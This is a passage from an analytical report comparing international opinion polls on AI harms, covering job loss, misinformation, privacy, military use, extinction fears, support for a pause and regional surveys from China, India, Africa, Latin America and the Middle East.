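Ranking harms by experience would also put every catastrophic harm at the bottom, because nobody has lived through human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Some safety rules exist to prevent harms that no one has experienced, much as rules for nuclear reactors have to deal with accidents worse than any so far. Regulators can use a survey of experienced harms to learn where people need help now, but not how much weight the public would give to preventing a disaster.

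Gillespie and colleagues found that views of AI's harms were similar across countries. Since general attitudes to AI vary widely, this would mean countries differ more over its benefits than its harms. In the 2026 Ipsos results, Europe and the Asia-Pacific fit this pattern, differing mainly in excitement, but North America did not, because people there were also more nervous.

### Privacy, truth and control over one's own life

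In October 2025, Ipsos asked 13,515 people whether AI would increase or decrease each of ten things: personal privacy, discrimination, social inequality and poverty, the digital divide, productivity, economic growth, people's accountability for what they do online, the distinction between human and machine, the boundary between truth and lies, and people's control over their own lives. The question was part of a survey on trust in the internet (Ipsos, 2025).

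The list includes several everyday harms that are not among the leading fears Public First found, but like Pew's question on jobs, it measures what people expect, not how much they worry.

The format also complicates ranking the harms, because the list mixes good outcomes, such as more privacy, with bad ones, such as more discrimination. A respondent who habitually answers "increase" would appear hopeful about privacy and economic growth but gloomy about discrimination and poverty. Response style can therefore change the order of the harms as well as how worried people appear about each one.

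The item "the control people have over their own lives" concerns everyday freedom, though it is also easy to misread as being about humans losing control of AI. When an algorithm sets an employee's shifts, the employee has less control over daily life, even if the employer could switch the algorithm off at any time. Answers to this item shouldn't count as evidence about whether people fear AI that no one can correct or shut down.

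Any list of harms meant for use outside Europe and North America should include privacy. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 84% of people in 16 countries were concerned about their online privacy, 11 points more than in 2021. In India, Kenya and South Africa, nearly everyone was worried about how companies and others handle their data. The questions were about the internet rather than AI, so the answers can't show whether Kenyans fear AI more for its threat to privacy or to jobs. But they make it unlikely that only people in rich countries with strict data laws care about privacy.

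More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. That could reflect a fear of foreign governments or companies more than a wish for privacy, since data kept at home may be easier for one's own government to inspect.

### Military use

The leading fears in the Public First and Morning Consult polls do not include military use by name. People who fear it may have chosen "misuse by bad actors", but someone who objects to their own government using AI to choose targets may not think of the government as a bad actor.

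The closest of YouGov's 17 areas was peace and security. People in all nine countries thought AI's effect on it so far had been negative on balance, but they could have been thinking of cyberattacks, terrorism or foreign propaganda as well as weapons.

In early 2021, Ipsos published the best-known international poll to ask directly about autonomous weapons. Ipsos conducted it in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty against such weapons. Ipsos described weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention and asked whether people supported or opposed their use in war. On average, 61% were opposed and 21% were in favour. Ipsos had also found 61% opposition in a 26-country poll two years earlier.

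The 61% figure measures opposition to autonomous weapons, not worry about them, so it can't be ranked beside the share of people who worry about losing jobs. A person may think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill but believe that such weapons will never come near their home. Someone else may support the weapons despite being frightened of them, because an enemy is building them. The poll also predates the release of ChatGPT, and people have since learned much more about what AI can do.

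Polls can also record fears about military AI under other categories. YouGov asked people in its nine countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. A respondent who thought a faulty AI warning system might start a nuclear war would probably have chosen nuclear war. The answers therefore don't show what people think might cause the disasters they chose.

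These answers also do not contradict the fear of losing control in Public First's poll. YouGov asked people to compare AI with other threats to humanity, whereas the fears in Public First's poll were all about AI. A person may fear losing control of AI more than any other AI harm and still think nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause human extinction.

### The results side by side

The table below gives the results for individual harms. "Leading" means a harm was among the most common worries, and "lower" means it was not. The YouGov numbers are net scores, and "negative" means a score below zero. The letters show which columns can be compared.

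| Harm | Public First, 15 countries (A) | Public First, United States (A) | Morning Consult, United States (B) | YouGov, Britain (C) | YouGov, Italy (C) | YouGov, Spain (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | leading | leading | leading | −56 | +6 | +10 |
| False information | – | leading | leading | negative | negative | negative |
| Privacy loss | – | – | leading | – | – | – |
| Misuse by bad actors | leading | – | – | – | – | – |
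| Damage to creative culture | – | – | – | −25 | +17 | +30 |
| Damage to democracy | – | – | – | negative | negative | negative |
| Damage to peace and security | – | – | – | negative | negative | negative |
| Loss of control or extinction | leading | lower | lower | – | – | – |

A dash marks a harm that was not on the list or that accounts of the poll do not single out, so it does not imply a low rank. Cells in the same column can be compared. Cells in the same row can be compared only under the same letter, and even the two Public First columns need care, because the firm may have used different questions for them. YouGov's entries for false information refer to AI's effect on news and the media, which also includes harms such as lost newspaper revenue.

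Job loss is the only harm with a result in every column. It leads in both American polls and in Public First's 15 countries together, but it is also the harm on which YouGov's countries differ most. Concern about false information is more consistent across countries. It also leads in both American polls, people in all nine YouGov countries think AI has been bad for the news, and nearly two-thirds of people in the Melbourne and KPMG survey worry about election manipulation. A rule against deceptive AI content would therefore address a common worry in many countries, including some where people think AI has been good for jobs so far.

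Where loss of control ranks is less certain. It is among the leading fears in the only poll here that includes it and covers both rich and emerging economies, but in the two American polls it, or existential risk, came below everyday harms. Polls that omit it can't resolve this. If YouGov had included "people's ability to control AI" as an eighteenth area, it might have scored better than news in every country, because most people probably think humans were still in control in August 2025. A question about the next 20 years could produce a very different answer.

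## Surveys that ask about extinction and loss of control

Results from polls that name a catastrophe vary widely with the question asked. In American polls since August 2025, 73% of people were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 16% put AI among the most likely causes of extinction. These figures are compatible because people can worry about a danger without expecting it or ranking it above other dangers.

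### How likely people think extinction is

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on the American magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Both shares are rough because of rounding, but thinking extinction likely seems to have little effect on whether voters treat AI as a political priority.

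Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Many people may also hold the belief only loosely. Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans in a Yahoo and YouGov poll that October thought AI would one day destroy humanity. But 61% of the same 1,770 people thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least one in ten must have given both answers. The two beliefs are compatible, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still set off a nuclear war, but people more probably judged each statement as it came up.

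Estimates also depend on the period asked about. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause extinction. 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no time limit, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. Some of the difference between the two polls may come from the answer options, because "somewhat likely" is easier to agree to than "moderately likely".

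People can also take the risk seriously while thinking extinction unlikely, which is one reason more people tend to worry about extinction than expect it. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) cites an American survey that asked for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Someone who answers 15% would have to tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely, yet has good reason to worry about it.

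### AI among the causes of extinction

Several polls ask people to compare AI with other threats to humanity. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 American adults a list of 11 possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. AI came fifth, chosen by 16%.

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, with no list to choose from. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. The table compares the results with those of the American poll and a 2023 British YouGov poll that supplied a list.

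| Cause | United States, from a list, 2025 | Britain, from a list, 2023 | Britain, no list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 17% | 9% |

About half as many Britons named AI without a list as with one. The effect of prompting is probably larger than that, because most people in the study without a list gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two each. The shares for most causes should therefore have been higher without a list. Those for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events were higher, but AI's was lower. AI accounted for roughly 3% of all answers without a list and 8.5% with one. The share for nuclear war was also lower without a list, but many people wrote just "war", which the researchers counted separately,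 and three-quarters named some kind of war or weapon of mass destruction. Prompting may not explain the whole difference, since the two British polls were a year apart and only the one without a list set a time limit.

Dutch and American respondents gave similar answers when asked without a list of options to choose from. Elsey and Moss cite a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, in which 11% of Dutch and 7% of American respondents named AI.

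Naming AI may also raise the level of concern. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 45% said the same of AI in a spring 2026 poll. Since AI is a technology, the first share should be at least as large as the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is also what one would expect if many people don't think of AI until a pollster mentions it.

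Elsey and Moss suggest that the unprompted figure may also be low because people think of AI but fear looking silly if they write it down. Rethink Priorities had looked for signs of such embarrassment in its 2023 poll by asking Americans to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People may have been hiding this belief and attributing it to others, but they may equally have been bad at guessing.

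Open-ended questions are better for judging how much extinction is already on people's minds, and so whether voters will press politicians about it unprompted, while questions that offer a list of harms are better for judging how people might respond once a government or campaign group has raised the subject.

The limit on the number of choices also affects AI's rank. In the American poll, 18% of Republicans but only 12% of Democrats chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. Yet in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Climate change probably explains the reversal. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their three choices on it, compared with only 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for AI.

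A six-point gap between groups of this size could be chance, but two other polls found a similar pattern. When Rethink Priorities let Americans pick only one cause, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI. In Britain, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were less likely than left-wing voters to name climate change and tended to be the most likely to name AI. Similarly, AI may rank low among causes of extinction in countries where people worry a great deal about climate change, however much they fear AI.

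### Levels of worry about extinction and loss of control

In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) reported that concern had risen after March 2025. But in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI, the figure was 45%, about the same as in 2023 (YouGov, 2026).

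Six months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. That is 28 points above the 45% in the April poll, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. In April, 18% said they weren't sure, and excluding them raises the 45% to 55%. "Threaten human survival" is also a weaker phrase than "cause the end of the human race", because humanity can survive a threat. Some of the remaining gap may be a real change. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes whistleblowers from leading AI companies warning of catastrophe that September.

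The April poll also allows a rough comparison with other harms. YouGov asked about 15 possible results of AI, and between 65% and 81% of people were concerned about each. Concern about extinction, which came in a separate question with the same answer options, was 20 points below the lowest of these. 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", level with deepfakes and the erosion of privacy. That phrase is broader than loss of control, since it also covers a bank letting software refuse loans. Still, the result suggests that many more people worry about humans giving up decisions to AI than about AI killing everyone.

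French opinion is similar. In *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA reports a 2026 survey it commissioned from the polling company OpinionWay. Three-quarters of respondents feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons. CeSIA campaigns for stronger rules, so it has an interest in high figures.

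Americans can be as likely to want their government to prevent loss of control of AI as to want it to protect jobs. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share want it to prioritize protecting workers.

### The Elders' poll in five countries

One of the few polls to ask about AI as a global threat in several countries outside the West dates from August 2024. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded, commissioned it from the consultancy Portland. According to The Elders' *Existential threats*, 10,659 people took part: 2,058 in the United States, 2,129 in South Africa, 2,118 in Brazil, 2,106 in India and 2,041 in Indonesia. (The national samples add up to only 10,452, and the summary doesn't explain the difference.)

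Across the five countries, 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. More people were worried about specific AI harms, including job losses from automation (81%) and AI-driven cyberattacks (80%). So at least 21% of respondents were worried about automation taking jobs but did not see AI as a significant threat. The 29% who said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks may overlap with any of these groups.

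The Elders give few results by country, and none for AI. They report that 62% of Americans saw climate change as a significant threat. If the countries have equal weight, the other four must have averaged about 80%.

The same arithmetic sets limits on the missing figures for AI. The average for South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia is the combined figure minus the American fifth, divided by four-fifths:

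(60% − 0.2 × US share) / 0.8

The American responses alone can't explain these results. If every American in the poll had called AI a significant threat, the average in the other four countries would still be 50%. If 45% of Americans had, it would be about 64%. Even if every American worried about job losses and cyberattacks, the averages in the other four countries would be at least 76% for job losses and 75% for cyberattacks.

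But people can call AI a "significant threat" without thinking of extinction. A call-centre worker in India, for example, might mean that it could wipe out call centres. The poll shows that concern about AI as a global threat was common in these four countries in 2024, but not how many people had human survival in mind.

### What students at two Chinese universities think

*Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports how 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University viewed AI's risks in April 2024. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. It received the fewest first-place rankings and had the lowest score when the researchers combined the full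 rankings. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 64% disagreed.

AI came last among Americans as well as among these students. In the Rethink Priorities poll a year earlier, only 4% of Americans chose AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

When Corvino and Li asked the students to rank only the risks of AI, existential risk ranked much higher. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices, at 27%, and existential risk came second. In the combined rankings, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. A harm that some people rank first and many others rank near the bottom will do better on first choices than on combined rankings, so existential risk probably divided the students more than misinformation did.

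A danger that most students dismissed could still come second because they were ranking seven risks, and students with everyday worries split their votes among options such as inequality, political tension and bias. Surveillance took 27% of first choices, so another risk could have come second with little more than 12%.

The survey represents students at two elite universities in Beijing, and perhaps only those willing to answer questions on a campus forum for a small payment. Corvino and Li warn against extending the results to China as a whole. They also note that students who had to supply a WeChat ID to be paid may have been careful about what they said, though this matters more for questions about government policy than for those about asteroids. The students' views are still of interest because many of them will go on to influential jobs.

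### Support for a pause or a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in the development of the most powerful AI systems. YouGov then found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities, whose question mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed with the letter, found 51% in favour and 25% against. Hearing both sides may have lowered support, but it can't explain the whole difference, because one of YouGov's versions also included a counter-argument and still found 60% in favour.

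American polls from autumn 2026 also find majority support for restraint. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. According to Common Dreams, 68% backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so it is unclear from this figure how many people would support a ban alone.

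CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People can hold this view and still oppose superintelligence, since they may want better medical AI without wanting machines that outthink everyone. But the finding suggests that support for a pause would fall if people took "pause" to mean a long halt to all AI.

These polls on superintelligence are all American. It is unclear whether anyone asked people in Asia, Africa or Latin America the same question in 2026, so claims that the world's public wants such a ban have no firm basis yet. The available evidence from outside the West is older and concerns a pause rather than a ban.

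The summary by The Elders reports that 79% of Chinese and 68% of French respondents thought AI development should pause, and that 55% of Taiwanese aged 30 and under supported a government moratorium. None of these figures comes from the five-country poll, which didn't cover China, France or Taiwan. The Elders attribute them to "desk research" and don't name a source, so readers can't check who answered or what the question was.

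The Chinese and French figures may come from a survey by the insurance company AXA (2023) and Ipsos of nearly 20,000 people in 15 countries. In that survey, 70% of the public agreed that research into AI and other disruptive technologies should be paused. The national figures of 68% and 79% are consistent with that average, and The Elders' line on France also uses the word "disruptive". If so, the question covered other technologies as well as AI, and the answers date from 2023.

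Other polls in China and France found less support for a pause. Among the Beijing students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43% opposed it. Corvino and Li also cite a Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, in which 27% supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and 6% supported a pause in all research on large models. Even added together, these shares are less than half of 79%. CeSIA's French survey found that 42% wanted either to slow AI development sharply or to pause it temporarily, while only 8% wanted to speed it up. Support for a pause alone must therefore be lower than 42%.

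*Frontline Workers Are More Concerned About AI Fueling Personal Data Crimes* (2025), from the Taiwan Social Change Survey, reports that nearly 65% of the public in Taiwan think AI development benefits society. People can believe that and still want a moratorium, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the 55%. None of the three percentages is reliable evidence of majority support until the original polls are found.

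### Whether extinction is a Western worry

Some commentators see fear of extinction from AI as a minority concern confined to rich Western countries. Alternatively, people in many countries may share the fear but rarely rank it first.

Only a minority of Americans think extinction is likely, but the evidence that the worry is confined to the West is much weaker. In a survey of predictions for 2023, Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. On average 27% thought so, and the share was much higher in India, Indonesia and China (World Economic Forum, 2023). Some respondents' habit of agreeing with statements may have raised those figures, and a program can cause problems without killing anyone. Still, if only Westerners found the idea of AI escaping control plausible, these three countries should have been at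 the bottom of the list.

The claim that people seldom put AI first has better support. AXA and Ipsos asked people to rank their top five from 25 risks to society over the next five to ten years, then scored the choices from five points for first place down to one for fifth. AI came 11th with the public, up from 19th a year earlier, even though 70% wanted a pause in AI research. The top worry about AI, among both the public and AXA's experts, was that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. So relatively few people ranked AI near the top, but many of those who did seem to have been thinking of catastrophe.

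We know much less about how widely people outside the West fear extinction itself. The Elders' poll asked about a "significant threat" and Ipsos about "problems", but neither asked about extinction. The Beijing students were asked about it, and only 17% saw such a threat, but they are too unusual a group to represent China, let alone India or Brazil. The polls make it hard to argue that people in those countries are unconcerned about AI as a global danger, but they don't establish that most people there fear for humanity's survival.

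## Surveys from China, India, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East

Large international polls use the same questionnaire in every country, usually written by pollsters in North America or Europe. Research institutes elsewhere have begun to ask their own questions, some about harms that these polls leave out, such as dependence on foreign AI or exclusion from its benefits. Their interviewers also reach people whom online panels miss, including many who have never heard of AI.

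### Young people in 33 markets

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* shows that there is no single non-Western view of AI. The research consultancy surveyed 31,960 people online in July and August 2025 and asked how serious a global problem they considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence". The table gives the share of Generation Z respondents who chose "very serious", the strongest of four answers.

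| Region | Share of Generation Z answering "very serious" |
|---|---|
| South and Southeast Asia | India 40%, Indonesia 39%, Singapore 30%, Vietnam 19%, Thailand 12% |
| East Asia | South Korea 21%, Hong Kong 19%, China 13%, Japan 12% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | South Africa 39%, Kenya 34%, Nigeria 28% |
| Middle East and North Africa | Saudi Arabia 30%, Türkiye 27%, Egypt 25%, Morocco 20% |
| Latin America | Mexico 33%, Argentina 30%, Colombia 29%, Peru 28%, Brazil 23% |
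| English-speaking West | United States 40%, Australia 34%, United Kingdom 30%, Canada 27% |
| Continental Europe | Poland 31%, Germany 24%, Portugal 20%, Spain 20%, France 18%, Sweden 18%, Netherlands 16%, Italy 13% |

The 12 Western markets average 24%, with a range of 13% to 40%, and the other 21 average 26%, with a range of 12% to 40%. Living outside the West is therefore almost useless for predicting a young person's answer, although it helps a good deal to know whether they live in India or China.

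Optimism about AI is a poor predictor of how serious people consider its dangers. In the surveys that Stanford HAI compiled, Indonesia and Thailand are both among the world's most optimistic countries, but young Indonesians were more than three times as likely as young Thais to call AI's dangers very serious.

GlobeScan surveyed about 970 people per market. If a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, each figure is based on roughly 240 people and has a margin of error of up to 6 points. That margin is too wide to rank the top four countries, but the 27-point gap between India and China is far too large to be chance. GlobeScan didn't ask about particular harms in this question, so the answers can't be used to rank them.

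### China

China's 13% fits with other signs that people there are fairly relaxed about AI. In Stanford HAI's figures, Chinese respondents agreed with most of the favourable statements about AI, and more than 80% of Chinese employees said they used it at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. But the 13% excludes anyone who chose "somewhat serious", so it may considerably understate worry.

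There is less evidence on which harms Chinese people fear most. Beijing students most often ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first, but they don't represent factory workers or pensioners, who may care more about layoffs or phone scams. Chinese institutions also survey the public, and their surveys may provide more information about fraud, data leaks and jobs than the international comparisons do.

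Official statements are no substitute for surveys of the public. When a government warns that AI could escape human control, it is explaining its policy, and its citizens may agree, disagree or never have thought about the risk.

### India

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points, the largest increase in any country Stanford HAI compared. The share who were excited also rose, by 2 points.

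Ipsos, which collected the data, measures the two feelings separately, so the national totals don't show which people account for the 14 points. They could all be people who are still excited, such as a programmer who uses AI all day and has started to wonder whether her employer will need her next year, which would mean many Indians have mixed feelings. They could equally be people who were never excited, which would mean the country is becoming more divided.

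Stanford HAI doesn't explain the rise in nervousness in India. Growing experience of AI is a plausible cause, since more than 80% of Indian employees in its figures use AI at work, and Pew found that people who know more about AI worry more about jobs. But experience alone can't explain why nervousness rose more in India than in China, where employees use AI at work about as much.

The true rise was probably a little smaller than 14 points. India's was the largest of some 30 national changes, and the largest change in such a group will usually be one that random error has inflated. If Ipsos questioned 1,000 Indians each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.4 points, so chance could not account for the whole rise.

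The level of concern about AI that surveys find in India also depends heavily on the question and the sample. In GlobeScan's online survey, young Indians were as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious, but Pew interviewed Indian adults face to face the same year and found them among the least concerned publics. Pew's figure excludes Indians who are as excited as they are concerned.

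None of these figures measures what Indians are nervous about. A useful list of harms for a survey in India would include some that an American pollster might not think of, such as AI that works badly in local languages. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a welfare office's chatbot that works in English and Hindi but misinterprets Santali could deny people money they are owed. Those people are also among the least likely to answer an online survey in English.

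### Africa

South Africa has the most informative national survey. The Human Sciences Research Council, a public research body, included questions about AI in the 2024/25 round of its annual survey of social attitudes. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank, designed the questions with Canadian and British funding. Fieldworkers interviewed more than 3,000 people across all nine provinces, in the official language each person preferred. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results.

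*One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (The Conversation, 2025), written by two of the researchers, reports that 37% of respondents had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. People got most of their information about AI from social media, and only 4% learned about it through formal education.

These answers differ sharply from those in online polls. In its 2026 survey, Ipsos found that 54% of respondents across all the countries it polled thought AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. Some of the gap comes from real differences between countries, but online panels also leave out the people least likely to have come across AI.

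Low awareness also makes South African opinion hard to summarise. Nearly 47% thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, and 40% leaned neither way. If fieldworkers asked everyone this question, the undecided 40% could be almost entirely the 37% who had never heard of AI. If they asked only people who had heard of it, the 47% would be about 30% of all adults (0.63 × 0.47).

The South Africans who did express worries talked about scams and about machines replacing or devaluing them. They were also uneasy about leaving care to unsupervised AI, wanted education to keep drawing on human experience, and feared for children who see harmful content online. Global lists of AI harms seldom include worse care or schooling, perhaps because their writers assume a machine would replace a service that already works and forget it might be the only one available.

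The researchers think South Africans are less concerned about technology taking over than about how to use it, or even how to get access to it. This is evidence against ranking loss of control near the top of South Africans' concerns. But its low rank partly reflects how few South Africans know about AI, since people who have never heard of it can't fear losing control of it.

In another South African poll, reported in TimesLIVE's *AI will make life easier but also stem critical thinking* (2025), the top worry was AI's effect on jobs (63%), narrowly ahead of the use of personal data (58%). The poll also found that 61% agreed that AI "can be used to spread misinformation", but this figure doesn't belong in the same ranking because people can agree with that statement without being worried. Still, 76% agreed that AI would make their daily lives easier.

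For most of Africa, the nearest evidence is about digital security in general. Afrobarometer, a network that surveys opinion across Africa, telephoned people in Angola, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania. Its *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) reports that 52% of internet users worried about the security of their personal information online, and 81% thought mobile phones more vulnerable than computers and other devices. The 52% figure is well below the near-universal worry about data that an online survey found in Kenya and South Africa, although the two surveys asked different questions.

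The results are relevant to AI mainly because of fraud. *Connected and Concerned*, by Asunka and English, dates the interviews to late 2024 and notes that African mobile money and banking run almost entirely on phones. Only a third of the internet users used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A scammer with a cloned voice would therefore be attacking the device where many people keep their money, which is often protected only by a password. It is unknown whether Africans fear such scams more than unemployment.

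Better data may take a while. Afrobarometer hopes to reach 40 countries in its current round, but the new themes it has announced are democratic resilience, Africa's place in international politics, financial inclusion and populism. A smaller project by Research ICT Africa looks more promising. *After Access surveys* (2026) describes national surveys of Kenya and Rwanda that include new questions on how often people use AI, how competent they feel with it and how they think it affects jobs and productivity. By June 2026 the institute had finished interviewing in Kenya and planned to publish the data later in the year.

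Rwanda is particularly important because the World Bank has long classed it as a low-income country, and most of the large polls leave such countries out. The researchers will also be able to compare the fears of people in different occupations, such as market traders and office clerks. The surveys will probably add little on catastrophic harms, because the topics the researchers list are all everyday ones.

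### Latin America

Latin America has the longest survey record of fear about job losses outside rich countries. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) combines the 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023 rounds of Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey. Of 48,403 people in 16 countries, 63% agreed that robots or AI threatened jobs (45.6% agreed and 17.5% strongly agreed).

That figure mixes several questions. The 2017 question was whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created. The 2018 question was whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and the question in the last two rounds covered only the respondent's own work over the next ten years. Cremaschi and colleagues treat the questions as equivalent, but the difference in wording matters, because YouGov's results from Western countries show that far more people expect jobs to disappear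 than fear for their own.

The 2018 round is the oddest, with about 84% agreeing or strongly agreeing and nobody strongly disagreeing. That is hard to believe in a survey of thousands of people, unless the interviewers offered different answer options that year. If the four rounds were of equal size, the other three must average about 56%. That is still a majority, but the apparent peak of fear in 2018 now looks more like a product of the questionnaire than a change of mood.

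Less educated Latin Americans were more afraid, as were people on the political left. Pew found the opposite pattern for education in many middle-income countries, largely because less educated people were unsure. Cremaschi and colleagues analysed only people who had answered every question, which probably excluded most of those who were unsure. Some less educated people may also have no opinion about the national labour market but still expect a machine to take over their own work.

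More recent evidence comes from single countries. Latinobarómetro's 2024 report, *La democracia resiliente*, has sections on crime, false information and climate change but none on AI.

*IIIa Encuesta de Percepción Social de la Inteligencia Artificial en Chile 2025* (Venegas Zúñiga, González Ibarra and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,376 adults in Chile through an online panel in September 2025. Of these, 48% saw AI mainly as an opportunity in their daily lives, 23% saw it as a threat and 28% weren't sure. In the richest of five social groups, 62% saw an opportunity.

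The researchers also asked Chileans for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Only 16% of answers fell into the two categories for danger and distrust, while 21% named some kind of technology. Unemployment and films such as *Terminator* came up less often. The danger category groups "control" and "dehumanisation" with fraud and manipulation, so catastrophic fears can't be separated from everyday ones, but neither kind dominates the answers.

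Chilean respondents could each name two groups that mainly benefit from AI. The youngest received 25% of all mentions, the most educated 18% and the richest 17%, while the poorest and women received 2% each. There were two mentions per person, so about a third of respondents named the rich and only about 4% named the poor, assuming nobody named the same group twice. AI use is also unequal, at 86% in the richest group and 43% in the poorest, even among people with enough internet access to join a panel.

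Someone who believes that AI will help other people but not her would find no matching option on a standard list of harms such as fraud, privacy and job loss, and might even count as unworried.

Unfair decisions by the state are another concern in the region. Luminate, a foundation that works on democracy and technology, commissioned a poll in which 54% of people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico opposed using AI to make court decisions. Half thought it unacceptable for AI to decide who receives social benefits. Results in the four countries were within 6 points of each other on courts and within 3 on benefits. According to Luminate, Ipsos questioned 4,003 people through an online panel in August and September 2024. People who depend on benefits and lack internet access therefore had little chance to take part. As with autonomous weapons, opposition to AI judges doesn't show how much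 people worry about them.

Low awareness of AI is probably less of an obstacle in Latin America than in South Africa. The Brazilian banking federation Febraban (2026) concluded from its June survey that "artificial intelligence" was already part of Brazilians' vocabulary. But recognising the term is only weak evidence of awareness, and even among Chile's online respondents, 8% couldn't say whether they had used AI.

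### The Middle East

In November 2025 the Al Habtoor Research Centre polled people in Arab societies about reliance on foreign AI and its effect on their culture. The poll is one of the weakest, though it has the most distinctive questions. Everyone who answered thought Arab societies depended on foreign AI models at least partly, and 82% saw a need for an Arab-made model. Nearly three-quarters thought foreign models influenced Arab values, with 36% calling the effect negative, 9% positive and 55% neutral.

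The centre collected answers through social media polls and emailed forms, and warns that they don't represent the population. It gives no sample size, but the percentages suggest that only 22 people answered. Every one matches a whole number of people out of 22; for example, 15 people would be 68%, 18 would be 82%, and one would be 4.5%. This pattern would be very unlikely if hundreds of people had answered. The poll is useful as a source of questions for a proper survey, but its 82% figure is not a reliable measure of Arab opinion.

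Larger surveys have focused on other topics. Arab Center Washington DC's *Arab Opinion Index 2025* covers 15 Arab countries, and its first seven sections are about living conditions, government, democracy, political participation, wars in the region, the Palestinian cause and relations between states.

The most serious gap is the lack of data on how people in the Middle East feel about AI in war. Gallup found mainly negative feelings about AI in Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and GlobeScan found that young Egyptians and Saudis were about as likely as young Germans and Britons to call AI's dangers very serious. Neither finding shows whether weapons are the reason. People who have lived through air strikes might rank military use first if a pollster gave them the option, or they might rank jobs first because they still need a wage during a war.

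### Harms that experts name on the public's behalf

Much of what readers hear about non-Western fears of AI comes from researchers. Asunka and English write that Africans must be more than "passive recipients of foreign technology". This is their own view, not a survey result, although one of them runs Afrobarometer. People in the South African survey were more practical and hoped that big technology companies would bring connectivity and jobs. A person could hold both views, wanting a foreign company's investment but resenting having no say over its products.

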